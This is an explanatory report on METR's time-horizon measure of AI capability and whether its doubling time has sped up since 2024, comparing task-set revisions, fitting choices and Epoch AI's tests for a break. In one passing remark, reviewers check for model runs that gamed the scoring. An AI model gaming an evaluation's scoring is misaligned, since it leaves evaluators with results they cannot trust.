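# Has the AI time-horizon doubling time sped up since 2024?

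## How METR measures a time horizon and a doubling time

A time horizon measures what an AI model can do by how long the same work takes people. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has since applied it to many of the leading language models. The horizons of the best models have grown roughly exponentially with release date, and the doubling time is the calendar time they take to double. METR's first estimate was about seven months, for models released between 2019 and early 2025. Fits to recent models alone give three to four months. Whether progress on these tasks has really sped up depends on whether the slope of the trend has changed.

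### Timing people on the tasks

The first version of the measure (TH1), described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), uses 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six take a person between one and thirty seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 come from HCAST, a METR collection of tasks that take from one minute to about thirty hours. The last seven are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, and METR counts each as eight hours long. In the middle of the range, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another, with only examples to go by, takes 56 minutes. Each task is self-contained, so an outsider can do it from the instructions, and a program scores the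 result.

METR employees timed themselves on the shortest tasks. For longer tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to work in the same environment as the AI, with bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. METR calculates a task's human time from successful attempts only, using the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n values. Attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours, where an ordinary average would give two and a half. If nobody succeeded under proper conditions, a researcher estimates the time.

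There is little data on how long each task takes people. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that people typically made about four attempts at each task in the revised set of 228 tasks (TH1.1), and that 29% of the human times are values assigned by an expert.

Some of METR's choices raise or lower all the times together. METR (2026) estimated that using the arithmetic mean would lengthen the average human time by about 25%. The choice of people matters much more. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few real issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A "two-hour task" therefore takes a competent newcomer two hours, but may take someone who knows the project only minutes.

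### From success rates to a horizon

METR then gives the same tasks to a model. A scaffold, a program that lets the model run commands and see the results, keeps it going until it submits an answer or runs out of budget. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times per task. METR now runs each model six times per task, according to its current results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR counts each run as a success or a failure. For tasks with a sliding score, it sets the pass mark at human level. Reviewers also look for runs in which the model gamed the scoring.

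Next comes a curve for each model, which gives the probability p of success on a task with human time t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b·log₂ t)))

This is logistic regression, the standard way of fitting a probability to yes-or-no outcomes. The expression a − b·log₂ t is the logarithm of the odds of success. The number a reflects the model's general ability, and b is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. METR chooses the a and b that best fit the model's successes and failures, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

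At the 50% horizon the odds are even and their logarithm is zero. So a = b·log₂ t, and the horizon is 2^(a/b).

For example, a model with b = 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 120 minutes has an a of about 4.14. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, or log-odds of about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4). Log-odds are 0 at the 50% horizon and rise by 0.6 each time the task length halves, so reaching 1.39 takes 1.39/0.6, or about 2.3, halvings. That divides the task length by about five, so the 80% horizon is about 24 minutes. The same curve gives this model a 65% chance of success on a one-hour task, 35% on a four-hour task and 14% on a sixteen-hour task.

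These values are realistic. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in their original sample, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The doubling times were almost identical, at 213 days for the 80% horizon and 212 for the 50% horizon. This agreement provides less support than it appears to, because each model has only two parameters and the 80% horizon is largely a by-product of the same fit. If b stays about the same from model to model, the two horizons keep a fixed ratio and have to double at the same rate. METR acknowledges that the two are not fully independent, and that better performance on very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon because it flattens the curve.

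METR calculates a confidence interval by repeating the calculation on thousands of random resamples of the task families, tasks and runs. The interval has usually run from about half the estimate to about twice the estimate. It is wider for the newest models because few of the tasks are long enough that these models fail them.

A horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, not how long it can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Tasks shorter than the horizon are not all safe to hand over, since the model in the illustration still fails at nearly a quarter of half-hour tasks. The 50% success rate also combines tasks on which a model performs very differently. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third, always failed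 on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From horizons to a doubling time

In the last step, METR estimates the doubling time from the frontier models, which are those whose horizon was the longest measured at their release. It plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against the date its developer announced it, then fits a straight line by ordinary least squares. With logarithms to base 2, the slope is the number of doublings per day, and the doubling time in days is one divided by the slope.

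For example, in its release of TH1.1, METR (2026) lists original estimates of 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). The time horizon rose tenfold, or 3.4 doublings, in about 23 months, so it doubled in just under seven months on average.

Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days, using all their frontier models from 2019 to early 2025. A revised version of the paper, which also covers OpenAI's o3, gives 207 days. Exponential growth fitted the data well, accounting for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Linear growth and hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date, fitted poorly. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the exponential growth is an empirical finding rather than a consequence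 of the method.

If horizons double every d days, they multiply by 2^(365/d) in a year. Small differences in d therefore make large differences in yearly growth, as the doubling times in METR's TH1.1 release show. The last column gives how long a one-hour horizon would take to reach 167 hours, a month of full-time work, if the pace held.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year | From 1 hour to 167 hours |
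|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 3.6 times | 48 months |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 6.9 times | 32 months |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 17 times | 22 months |

The slope of the trend line is more robust than any single horizon estimate. If METR's contractors all took twice as long as they should have, every horizon estimate would be twice too long and every point on the logarithmic chart would shift up by the same amount, leaving the slope unchanged. Similarly, when resampling draws unusually easy tasks, the horizons of all models rise together, so the slope changes less than the horizons do.

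*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

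Errors that grow with task length do not cancel, though. If METR's human times were right for tasks of about five minutes but twice as long as they should be for tasks of about an hour, the time horizon would really have doubled 2.4 times from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a doubling time of nearly ten months. The same mistake would affect the long-run figure far less than a figure for a short recent window, because the horizon has doubled about ten times since 2019.

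METR's note on limitations cites a warning of this kind from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that consistently misjudging the length of the longer tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025, because most of them have no timed human attempts. ErnestScribbler suggests another possible source of distortion, which could not be tested with the public data. More skilled people may have taken on the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and growth look slower.

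Some doublings may also be harder than others. In fitting its curve, METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the data, and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost steadily elsewhere. By their estimate, going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are a factor of ten. A change in the doubling time could therefore partly reflect which part of the scale the models were crossing at the time.

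### Three questions about a speed-up

Kwa and colleagues, who introduced the metric in March 2025, wrote that the trend "may have accelerated in 2024". OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were both above the long-run trend line, and an exploratory fit to 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of about three months. They put little weight on this because they had only six models from 2024 and early 2025 and found the gap hard to tell from noise, although it persisted when they changed the method, for example by giving partial credit.

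People who say the trend has sped up can mean several things, and evidence for one may not support another.

The most modest claim is that the recent slope is steeper than the long-run slope. To test this, one fits a line to recent models and another to a longer period, then checks whether the slopes differ by more than chance would produce. The long-run line that gives a seven-month doubling time already includes models from 2024 and early 2025, which make it steeper, so it is fairer to compare recent models with those released before 2024.

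A stronger claim is that the slope changed at a particular point, for instance when developers began to train reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. A steeper recent slope does not establish this, because a curve that bends gently upwards throughout would also be steeper recently. Such a curve would have no date of change and no single doubling time. Kwa and colleagues give a reason to expect this kind of bend eventually. An AI that could do every task a human expert can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, and exponential growth never reaches infinity in a finite time. They recommended a formal test for a change of slope in 2024 but did not run one.

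Whether a faster pace will last depends on its cause. Kwa and colleagues suggested that the growth since 2024 might come from reinforcement learning that trains models to carry out long sequences of actions. This training could be a one-time boost, with growth slowing again once developers have used up the easy gains, or it could be a more efficient way to lengthen horizons that keeps producing gains. They leaned towards the second view. They also expected limits on computing power to slow growth somewhat, and they expected growth to speed up once AI systems do a substantial share of AI research, probably when horizons reach tens of hours.

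## What METR's measurements since 2024 give as the doubling time

Kwa and colleagues suggested in March 2025 that the trend might have sped up, but they had data on only six recent models. METR kept measuring new models, and every one that set a record during the rest of 2025 had a longer time horizon than a seven-month doubling time would have predicted. How much longer depends a good deal on which version of the task set is used.

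### From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5

On the original tasks (TH1), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 56 minutes, with a confidence interval of 28 to 94 minutes. OpenAI released o3 seven weeks later, in April 2025, and METR measured its horizon at 94 minutes. The revised version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reports that o3 was significantly above the long-run trend (p = 0.006), meaning that a gap that large would arise by chance about six times in a thousand if the old trend still held. It also gives a doubling time of 143 days using models from 2024, compared with about three months in the first version. That difference is not surprising with so few models.

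Claude Opus 4 followed in May 2025 and scored slightly below o3, so it was never a frontier model and does not affect the trend line. GPT-5 set a new record in August, and Claude Opus 4.5 doubled GPT-5's horizon in November. The table gives METR's estimates in minutes on TH1 and on the revised tasks (TH1.1), with confidence intervals in parentheses. It includes two versions of GPT-4 because the doubling time since 2023 depends heavily on them.

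| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
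| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

If the horizon had kept doubling every 212 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes, it would have reached 66 minutes when o3 came out, 96 at GPT-5 and 137 at Opus 4.5. METR measured 94, 138 and 289 minutes for those models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already above the long-run trend line, so projections from the line itself would be even lower.

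On TH1, however, all three predictions fall inside the confidence intervals, so no single measurement ruled out the old pace. METR wrote in January 2026 that its 2025 measurements had shown a rate of increase "consistent with historical trends". On TH1.1, the same calculation starts from 60 minutes and predicts 71, 103 and 147 minutes, each just below the model's confidence interval, so the same models look too good for the old trend on this set of tasks. This is not a proper test, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's own horizon is uncertain and the errors of different models tend to move together.

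### The January 2026 revision

METR revised the task set mainly because few of its tasks were still too hard for the best models. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, which took the total from 170 to 228. It also changed 53 of the tasks it kept: 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new human completion time, and 13 got both. METR removed or changed tasks mostly because they had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. The new tasks all came from HCAST and had passed METR's quality checks only after the first paper.

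METR's revision raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals around the estimates for the strongest models. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had human timings for only five of the 31 long tasks, down from six of the original 14, and estimated how long the rest take.

METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured on TH1. It left out some of the others because they were no longer available, and some because they had been so far from the frontier at release that they could hardly affect the trend. Re-estimating GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required major changes to the scaffold.

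The horizon estimates in the table fell for older models and rose for newer ones, and both changes make recent growth look faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It considers the revised set better overall and worth the slight change in what the horizon measures. That seems reasonable, but it means some of the faster growth on TH1.1 comes from the choice of tasks.

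METR also changed the software that runs the tests, moving from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source one from the UK AI Security Institute. This change matters less. When METR ran five models on the old tasks with both systems, the results moved in both directions, with o3 falling from 94 minutes to 78 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rising from 122 to 164. Only GPT-4o and o3 had significantly different success rates, and both did better on Vivaria. When METR ran three models on the revised tasks with both systems, the horizons were nearly the same. The switch also cannot explain why the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, because METR ran that model on the revised tasks with Vivaria, before the model was withdrawn.

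### Doubling times by task set and starting year

METR fitted trend lines to both sets of estimates, using three starting points. Only some of the results come with confidence intervals.

| Models in the fit | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

METR's table gives no interval for some doubling times, including the shortest, which come from the fits that start in 2024. These fits also cover the shortest period, so one or two unusual models can change their results more, and the 89-day figure is the least secure in the table.

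News reports often give the doubling time as four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, attributes that figure to METR's original plot, but the original figure was seven months. Four months matches the TH1.1 fit from 2023, which gives 131 days, or 4.3 months. The TH1.1 fit from 2024 gives just under three months. A forum post about the revision, *METR Time Horizons*, has "Now 10x/Year" in its title, which is equivalent to doubling every 110 days and falls between the two TH1.1 fits. All of these figures can be taken for "the recent METR trend", though they refer to different models or different tasks.

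The long-run doubling time of 196 days falls within the TH1 interval for the fit from 2023 (129 to 211 days), so the TH1 data could not clearly distinguish growth since 2023 from growth since 2019. The revised TH1.1 interval (107 to 161 days) is entirely below 196 days.

TH1.1's estimate of the doubling time since 2023, 131 days, falls within the TH1 interval, but METR points out why this is weak evidence that the two estimates are compatible. Its intervals describe how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas TH1 and TH1.1 share 155 tasks, some of them edited. Two sets that overlap this much should give closer estimates than two independent sets.

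The doubling time for the whole period did not change. One reason is that METR kept the TH1 estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the early end of the line stayed where it was. Another is that points near the two ends of a least-squares line have the most effect on its slope. Lowering GPT-4's estimate therefore makes the line steeper in a fit that begins in 2023, where GPT-4 is at the early end, but mostly shifts the whole line down in a fit that begins in 2019, where GPT-4 is nearer the middle.

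The changes to recent models are also small compared with the growth since 2019. Raising Opus 4.5's horizon by 11% adds about 0.15 of a doubling, while the horizon has doubled about 13 times since GPT-2's two seconds. METR did find that a straight line fitted the points slightly less well after the revision. That would happen if the middle points fell and the latest ones rose, and it is a small sign of a bend in the trend that is not visible in the unchanged 196-day doubling time.

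### How much depends on GPT-4

Comparing two models at a time makes the effect of GPT-4 easier to see, though these comparisons are not METR's fits or estimates of the trend. GPT-4 was released in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, 713 days later. Between them, the horizon on TH1 rose from 5.4 minutes to 56 minutes, which is 3.37 doublings, or one about every 211 days. The other entries are calculated the same way.

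| Pair of models | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 211 days | 174 days |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 175 days | 117 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | 115 days | 113 days |

The pace after Claude 3.7 Sonnet is almost the same on both task sets, but the pace before it differs. Growth after Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 1.8 times as fast on TH1, and about 1.5 times as fast on TH1.1, as growth between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Almost all of this difference comes from GPT-4's score. Using the TH1.1 score for GPT-4 and the TH1 scores for the other models gives an earlier doubling time of 178 days and a speed-up of about 1.5 times.

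The revision made growth since 2023 look faster but made the change of pace in early 2025 look smaller. Both are possible because a lower starting point also means more growth before the change.

If the trend starts from the November 2023 version of GPT-4, the doubling time on TH1.1 is nearly the same before Claude 3.7 Sonnet (117 days) as after it (113 days). The November version did clearly better than the March version on TH1, but the two are level on TH1.1, so all the growth between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet falls in the 16 months after November 2023. If these numbers contain a turning point, it is around the end of 2023 rather than in early 2025.

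Relying so heavily on GPT-4 is awkward because its horizon falls in a range where the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and they suggest that going from a 4-minute horizon to a 15-minute one may be a very small improvement. So a modest change in how many of these tasks GPT-4 passes could move its horizon by a few minutes, which can be a whole doubling at this end of the scale.

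The late end is also uncertain, in this case because Opus 4.5 has such a wide interval. If its true horizon on TH1.1 were 170 minutes, the lower limit, the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be 182 days, no faster than the 174 days before that model. At the upper limit of 729 minutes, it would be 76 days. This range somewhat exaggerates the uncertainty, because the errors in the two models' estimates are correlated.

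### The March 2026 correction and later models

METR measured several more models in February 2026. As of late March, it estimated horizons of about 3.7 hours for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, about 5.9 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and about 5.8 hours for its GPT-5.3-Codex. Claude Opus 4.6 had a much longer estimated horizon of about 12 hours, though Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

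Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and her forecast allowed for the possibility that growth had sped up. By February, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. At a seven-month doubling time, going from Opus 4.5's horizon to 12 hours should have taken about nine months, but Anthropic released the two models two and a half months apart. In March, Cotra guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure them. That would require a doubling about every three and a half months.

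However, a single jump between two models is poor evidence of a new pace. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 implies a doubling time of about 57 days based on Opus 4.6's central estimate, but anywhere from under three weeks to about 21 months across its interval.

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. METR (2026) explains in a note on its modelling assumptions that it had until then used regularization, which penalises large coefficients to keep a fit from following noise too closely. The penalty probably made the curves too flat. For a model that passes most of the tasks, the 50% point is near or beyond the longest ones, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The penalty would therefore have lengthened the horizons of the strongest models most. This is consistent with PulseAugur's *METR clarifies AI time horizon metric, highlighting modeling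 assumptions and limitations*, an AI-written summary, which says the correction lowered the horizons of newer models more than those of older ones.

An error like this affects the slope. METR estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes in January and about 294 minutes (4.9 hours) after the correction. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed at 60 minutes, the illustrative doubling time between the two models rises from 113 days to about 119. The TH1.1 doubling times of 131 and 89 days date from January and contain the error, so they are probably a little too short. But an 8% change in one horizon is far too small to bring the doubling time back to seven months.

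After the correction, METR added GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to its results page in April and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, when it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The page had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February had already described TH1.1 as nearly saturated, soon after its release. According to Newsroom America, METR released an updated plot in November 2026, adding tasks with far longer estimated human times than those in the original set.

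## How to test whether the trend changed: start dates, models and curves

On TH1.1, METR's doubling time is 196, 131 or 89 days, depending on the year the fit starts. Analysts also choose which models to include and what kind of curve to fit, and any of these choices can create an apparent speed-up or hide a real one.

### The start date

Choosing a break date by looking for where the points on the chart start to climb faster, then fitting a new line from there, exaggerates the evidence for a speed-up. A standard significance test for one break date, fixed in advance, has a 5% chance of finding a break in a trend that never changed. Trying ten dates and reporting the best one would raise that chance to 40% if the tests were independent. In practice, the tests share most of their data, so the chance is lower than 40% but still above 5%.

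Kwa and colleagues' exploratory fit to about six recent models was open to this objection. The models released after March 2025 are a better test, because Kwa and colleagues published their suspicion before anyone could measure those models. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about every 115 days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already above the old trend line, so starting from it should, if anything, make the later growth look slower.

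Starting in 2019 has a different problem because the earliest points come from tasks lasting a few seconds. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a co-author of the original paper, explained that one can score GPT-2 on such a task by comparing the probabilities it gives to the possible answers. This method is more like a multiple-choice quiz than software work, and it does not carry over to longer tasks. Rein also guessed that BERT, an older Google model, would have passed the same easy questions. If so, the real trend began earlier and rose more slowly than METR's line, which would make any later speed-up slightly larger.

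It is reasonable to give these points less weight, but errors in them cannot explain the difference between early and recent growth. The horizon grew from about two seconds with GPT-2 to between 3.5 and 5.5 minutes with GPT-4, depending on the task set. That is about seven doublings in 49 months, or one every seven months, and the calculation uses no models from 2024 or later. If GPT-2's true horizon was four seconds, the horizon doubled every eight months. For it to have doubled every four months, GPT-2's horizon would have had to be less than a tenth of a second.

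A fit that starts in 2023 avoids the seconds-long tasks but begins in a range where the estimates depend heavily on the statistical method. When Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, horizons between 2 and 15 minutes changed most, and some moved outside METR's confidence intervals.

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, divided the record by calendar year. In August 2025, soon after GPT-5's release, he put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically, which made progress in 2025 about 50% faster than the historical rate. But he cautioned that the data also fitted a one-time bump when o3 came out, with growth since then closer to the old pace. METR's TH1 estimates fit that reading, with the horizon growing at a rate of one doubling every 68 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, and one every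 204 days between o3 and GPT-5.

Later measurements make the bump less likely. On TH1.1, the time horizon doubled every 137 days between o3 and GPT-5. Between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, it doubled every 137 days on TH1 and every 158 days on TH1.1, so growth stayed faster than the historical rate after o3 on both sets. Greenblatt expected doubling times of around 170 days over the following two years. At that pace, GPT-5's 214 minutes would have grown to about 7.5 hours by the release of Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated 12 hours, with a lower limit of 5.3 hours, so his forecast looks too slow but is still within the margin of error.

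### The models

METR fits its lines to frontier models only, which makes sense for a question about the best available AI. A small model released late in the period would pull the line down even if the frontier hadn't slowed. But a model is more likely to set a record if METR overestimated its time horizon. If the errors were always the same size, this would raise the whole line without changing its slope. The errors have grown as the tasks have become too easy, however, so luck has probably inflated the newest records more than the older ones.

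The trend also depends on which models METR measures. METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited capacity and gives priority to evaluations that inform assessments of the risks from autonomous AI. Missing a record-setting model matters little if METR measures the next one, but it matters more at the end of the trend line, where a single point can change the slope a good deal. The models METR had not measured by May 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were at the end of the line.

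The choice of models also affects the comparison between METR's task sets. METR counted 17 frontier models on TH1 and 11 on TH1.1. Grok 4 (109 minutes), Claude Opus 4.1 (114 minutes) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (173 minutes) set records on TH1 in 2025, but METR had not re-estimated any of them when it published the TH1.1 trend in January 2026.

The choice of models can change the estimated doubling time even when the scores stay the same. A line fitted to the TH1 scores of all seven frontier models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of about 147 days. Leaving out the three models without TH1.1 estimates shortens it to 124 days. Most of that change comes from leaving out GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released within a week of Opus 4.5 and which had a much shorter horizon. Keeping those three models but leaving out Opus 4.5 gives 179 days. So part of the difference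 between METR's 165-day and 131-day estimates for growth since 2023 may come from the list of models rather than the tasks.

None of these variations reproduces the 212-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues first reported. But a fit to one year of frontier models is too fragile to distinguish a four-month doubling time from a six-month one.

### The curve

On a logarithmic chart, two straight lines that meet at a break can look much like a curve that steepens throughout, but they lead to very different forecasts. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months.

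METR's 2025 comparison, which covered models released up to March of that year, favoured an exponential curve over a linear or hyperbolic one. METR also rejected a logistic curve, in which growth eventually levels off, because it had seen no sign of slowing, and without one, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The comparison rules out some extreme shapes over the whole period, but it is weak evidence about a recent change of pace. It did not include a line with a break in it, and only the last few models in the data could have shown the effect of a change in 2024.

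Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports a more direct test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, used four measures of progress:

- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon on TH1.1
- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

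Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The first was a straight line. The second was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The third was a line that could break once, at whichever date best fit the data. The other five steepen over time, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola.

A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a straight line, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data that had not been used to fit them. For time horizons, it first fitted each curve to the models released up to January 2024 and used it to predict later ones. It then added one observation at a time, refitting the curves and predicting again until no data remained. The main score was the root mean square error, a kind of average that gives large errors more weight, over the next six months. Epoch AI chose this window in advance.

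The scoring was repeated with individual observations or blocks of data removed, to check whether the best-scoring curve stayed ahead. Any curve that beat it in at least 5% of these repeats also counted as one of the best.

All the measures except WeirdML V2 showed strong evidence of a speed-up compared with a single line from 2023 onwards. On those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved roughly two to three times as fast. These conclusions held whether Epoch AI used only record-setting models or all the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also held when it adjusted for the more frequent releases of recent years.

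This is better evidence than a steep line through the latest points, and it does not depend on GPT-2 or GPT-3. But reasoning models were already known to have done well by April 2026, so dividing the models this way involves some hindsight, even when the scoring does not. Several of the steepening curves also did well on each individual measure, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. The test makes a single unchanging exponential since 2023 unlikely, but does not establish whether the trend changed abruptly or gradually.

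WeirdML V2 may differ because it gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on this setting in recent training. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a separate analysis that converts the benchmark's scores into time horizons, also found that a single curve fitted well from June 2023 to February 2026. It had no ground truth for its human baseline and relied on language models instead.

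The date of the change is less certain than whether a change occurred. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts it in April 2024 for the ECI, with growth 90% faster afterwards, and in October 2024 for METR's horizons, with growth 40% faster. A 40% speed-up would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, five months after the ECI break and just before the METR break. The comparison of individual models on TH1.1 pointed to an earlier date, around the end of 2023.

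### Whether reasoning models caused it

Reasoning models may have caused the speed-up, since its timing and its pattern across subjects both roughly fit. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for correct answers and works best where a program can check the answer. The three measures on which Epoch AI found a speed-up draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where such checks are easy. Because the measures share this emphasis, they are not three independent confirmations of a general speed-up in AI.

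A 2026 study measured the time horizons of models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Their horizon doubled about every 373 days and kept up with METR's trend until about GPT-4. This is what we would expect if most of the extra growth in METR's trend since then came from models working through problems in writing. But GPT-4 came out 18 months before o1-preview, so if the trends diverged that early, ordinary models must have been gaining from written reasoning before developers trained models specifically for it.

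The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Over the same few months in 2024, developers used more reinforcement learning, let models write out long reasoning and used more computing power for each answer. Epoch AI uses "reasoning model" as a convenient label for all of these changes.

The argument that the gain will fade is that developers cannot keep increasing the computing power for reinforcement learning so quickly. When reinforcement learning takes up only 1% of a training budget, a developer can increase it tenfold while adding only about 9% to the whole budget. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. Growth in horizons would then fall back towards its earlier pace, perhaps in 2026 or 2027, unless developers found a new source of improvement. The same reasoning applies to the computing power used to answer, because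 users will not pay for ever longer answers.

Even a temporary speed-up would have a lasting effect. If the horizon doubled every three and a half months for two years, instead of every seven, it would end up about ten times longer than it would have been. If growth then returned to the old rate, the new trend line would run parallel to the old one but well above it. A single line fitted across the whole period would be too steep to forecast later growth.

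Measurements up to early 2026 do not show the predicted slowdown, and Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon suggests the opposite. This is weak evidence against the argument, because METR's estimates became very uncertain around the time the slowdown was supposed to begin.

### Other measures of progress

METR has also checked whether fast growth is peculiar to its own tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks from public scores. For benchmarks with results for individual tasks or difficulty levels, it fitted a version of METR's usual curve. For those with only an overall score, it assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as it does on METR's own tasks, then calculated the horizon that would produce that score.

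| Domain | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests and programming | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Using a computer through websites or screen images | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |

A doubling time of around four months was therefore not unusual for work of this kind. METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential.

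The study is much less useful for dating a change. Many of the benchmarks cover only a short period. The scores for LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming benchmark, begin with Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, so they include nothing from before the suspected speed-up. Some of the growth rates are also probably too high. METR found that the overall-score method gave steeper growth than more detailed data on science questions, contest mathematics and competitive programming. METR also suspects that benchmark designers favour subjects in which AI is about to improve.

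More recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing employees. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers were included, the estimate was 1.4.

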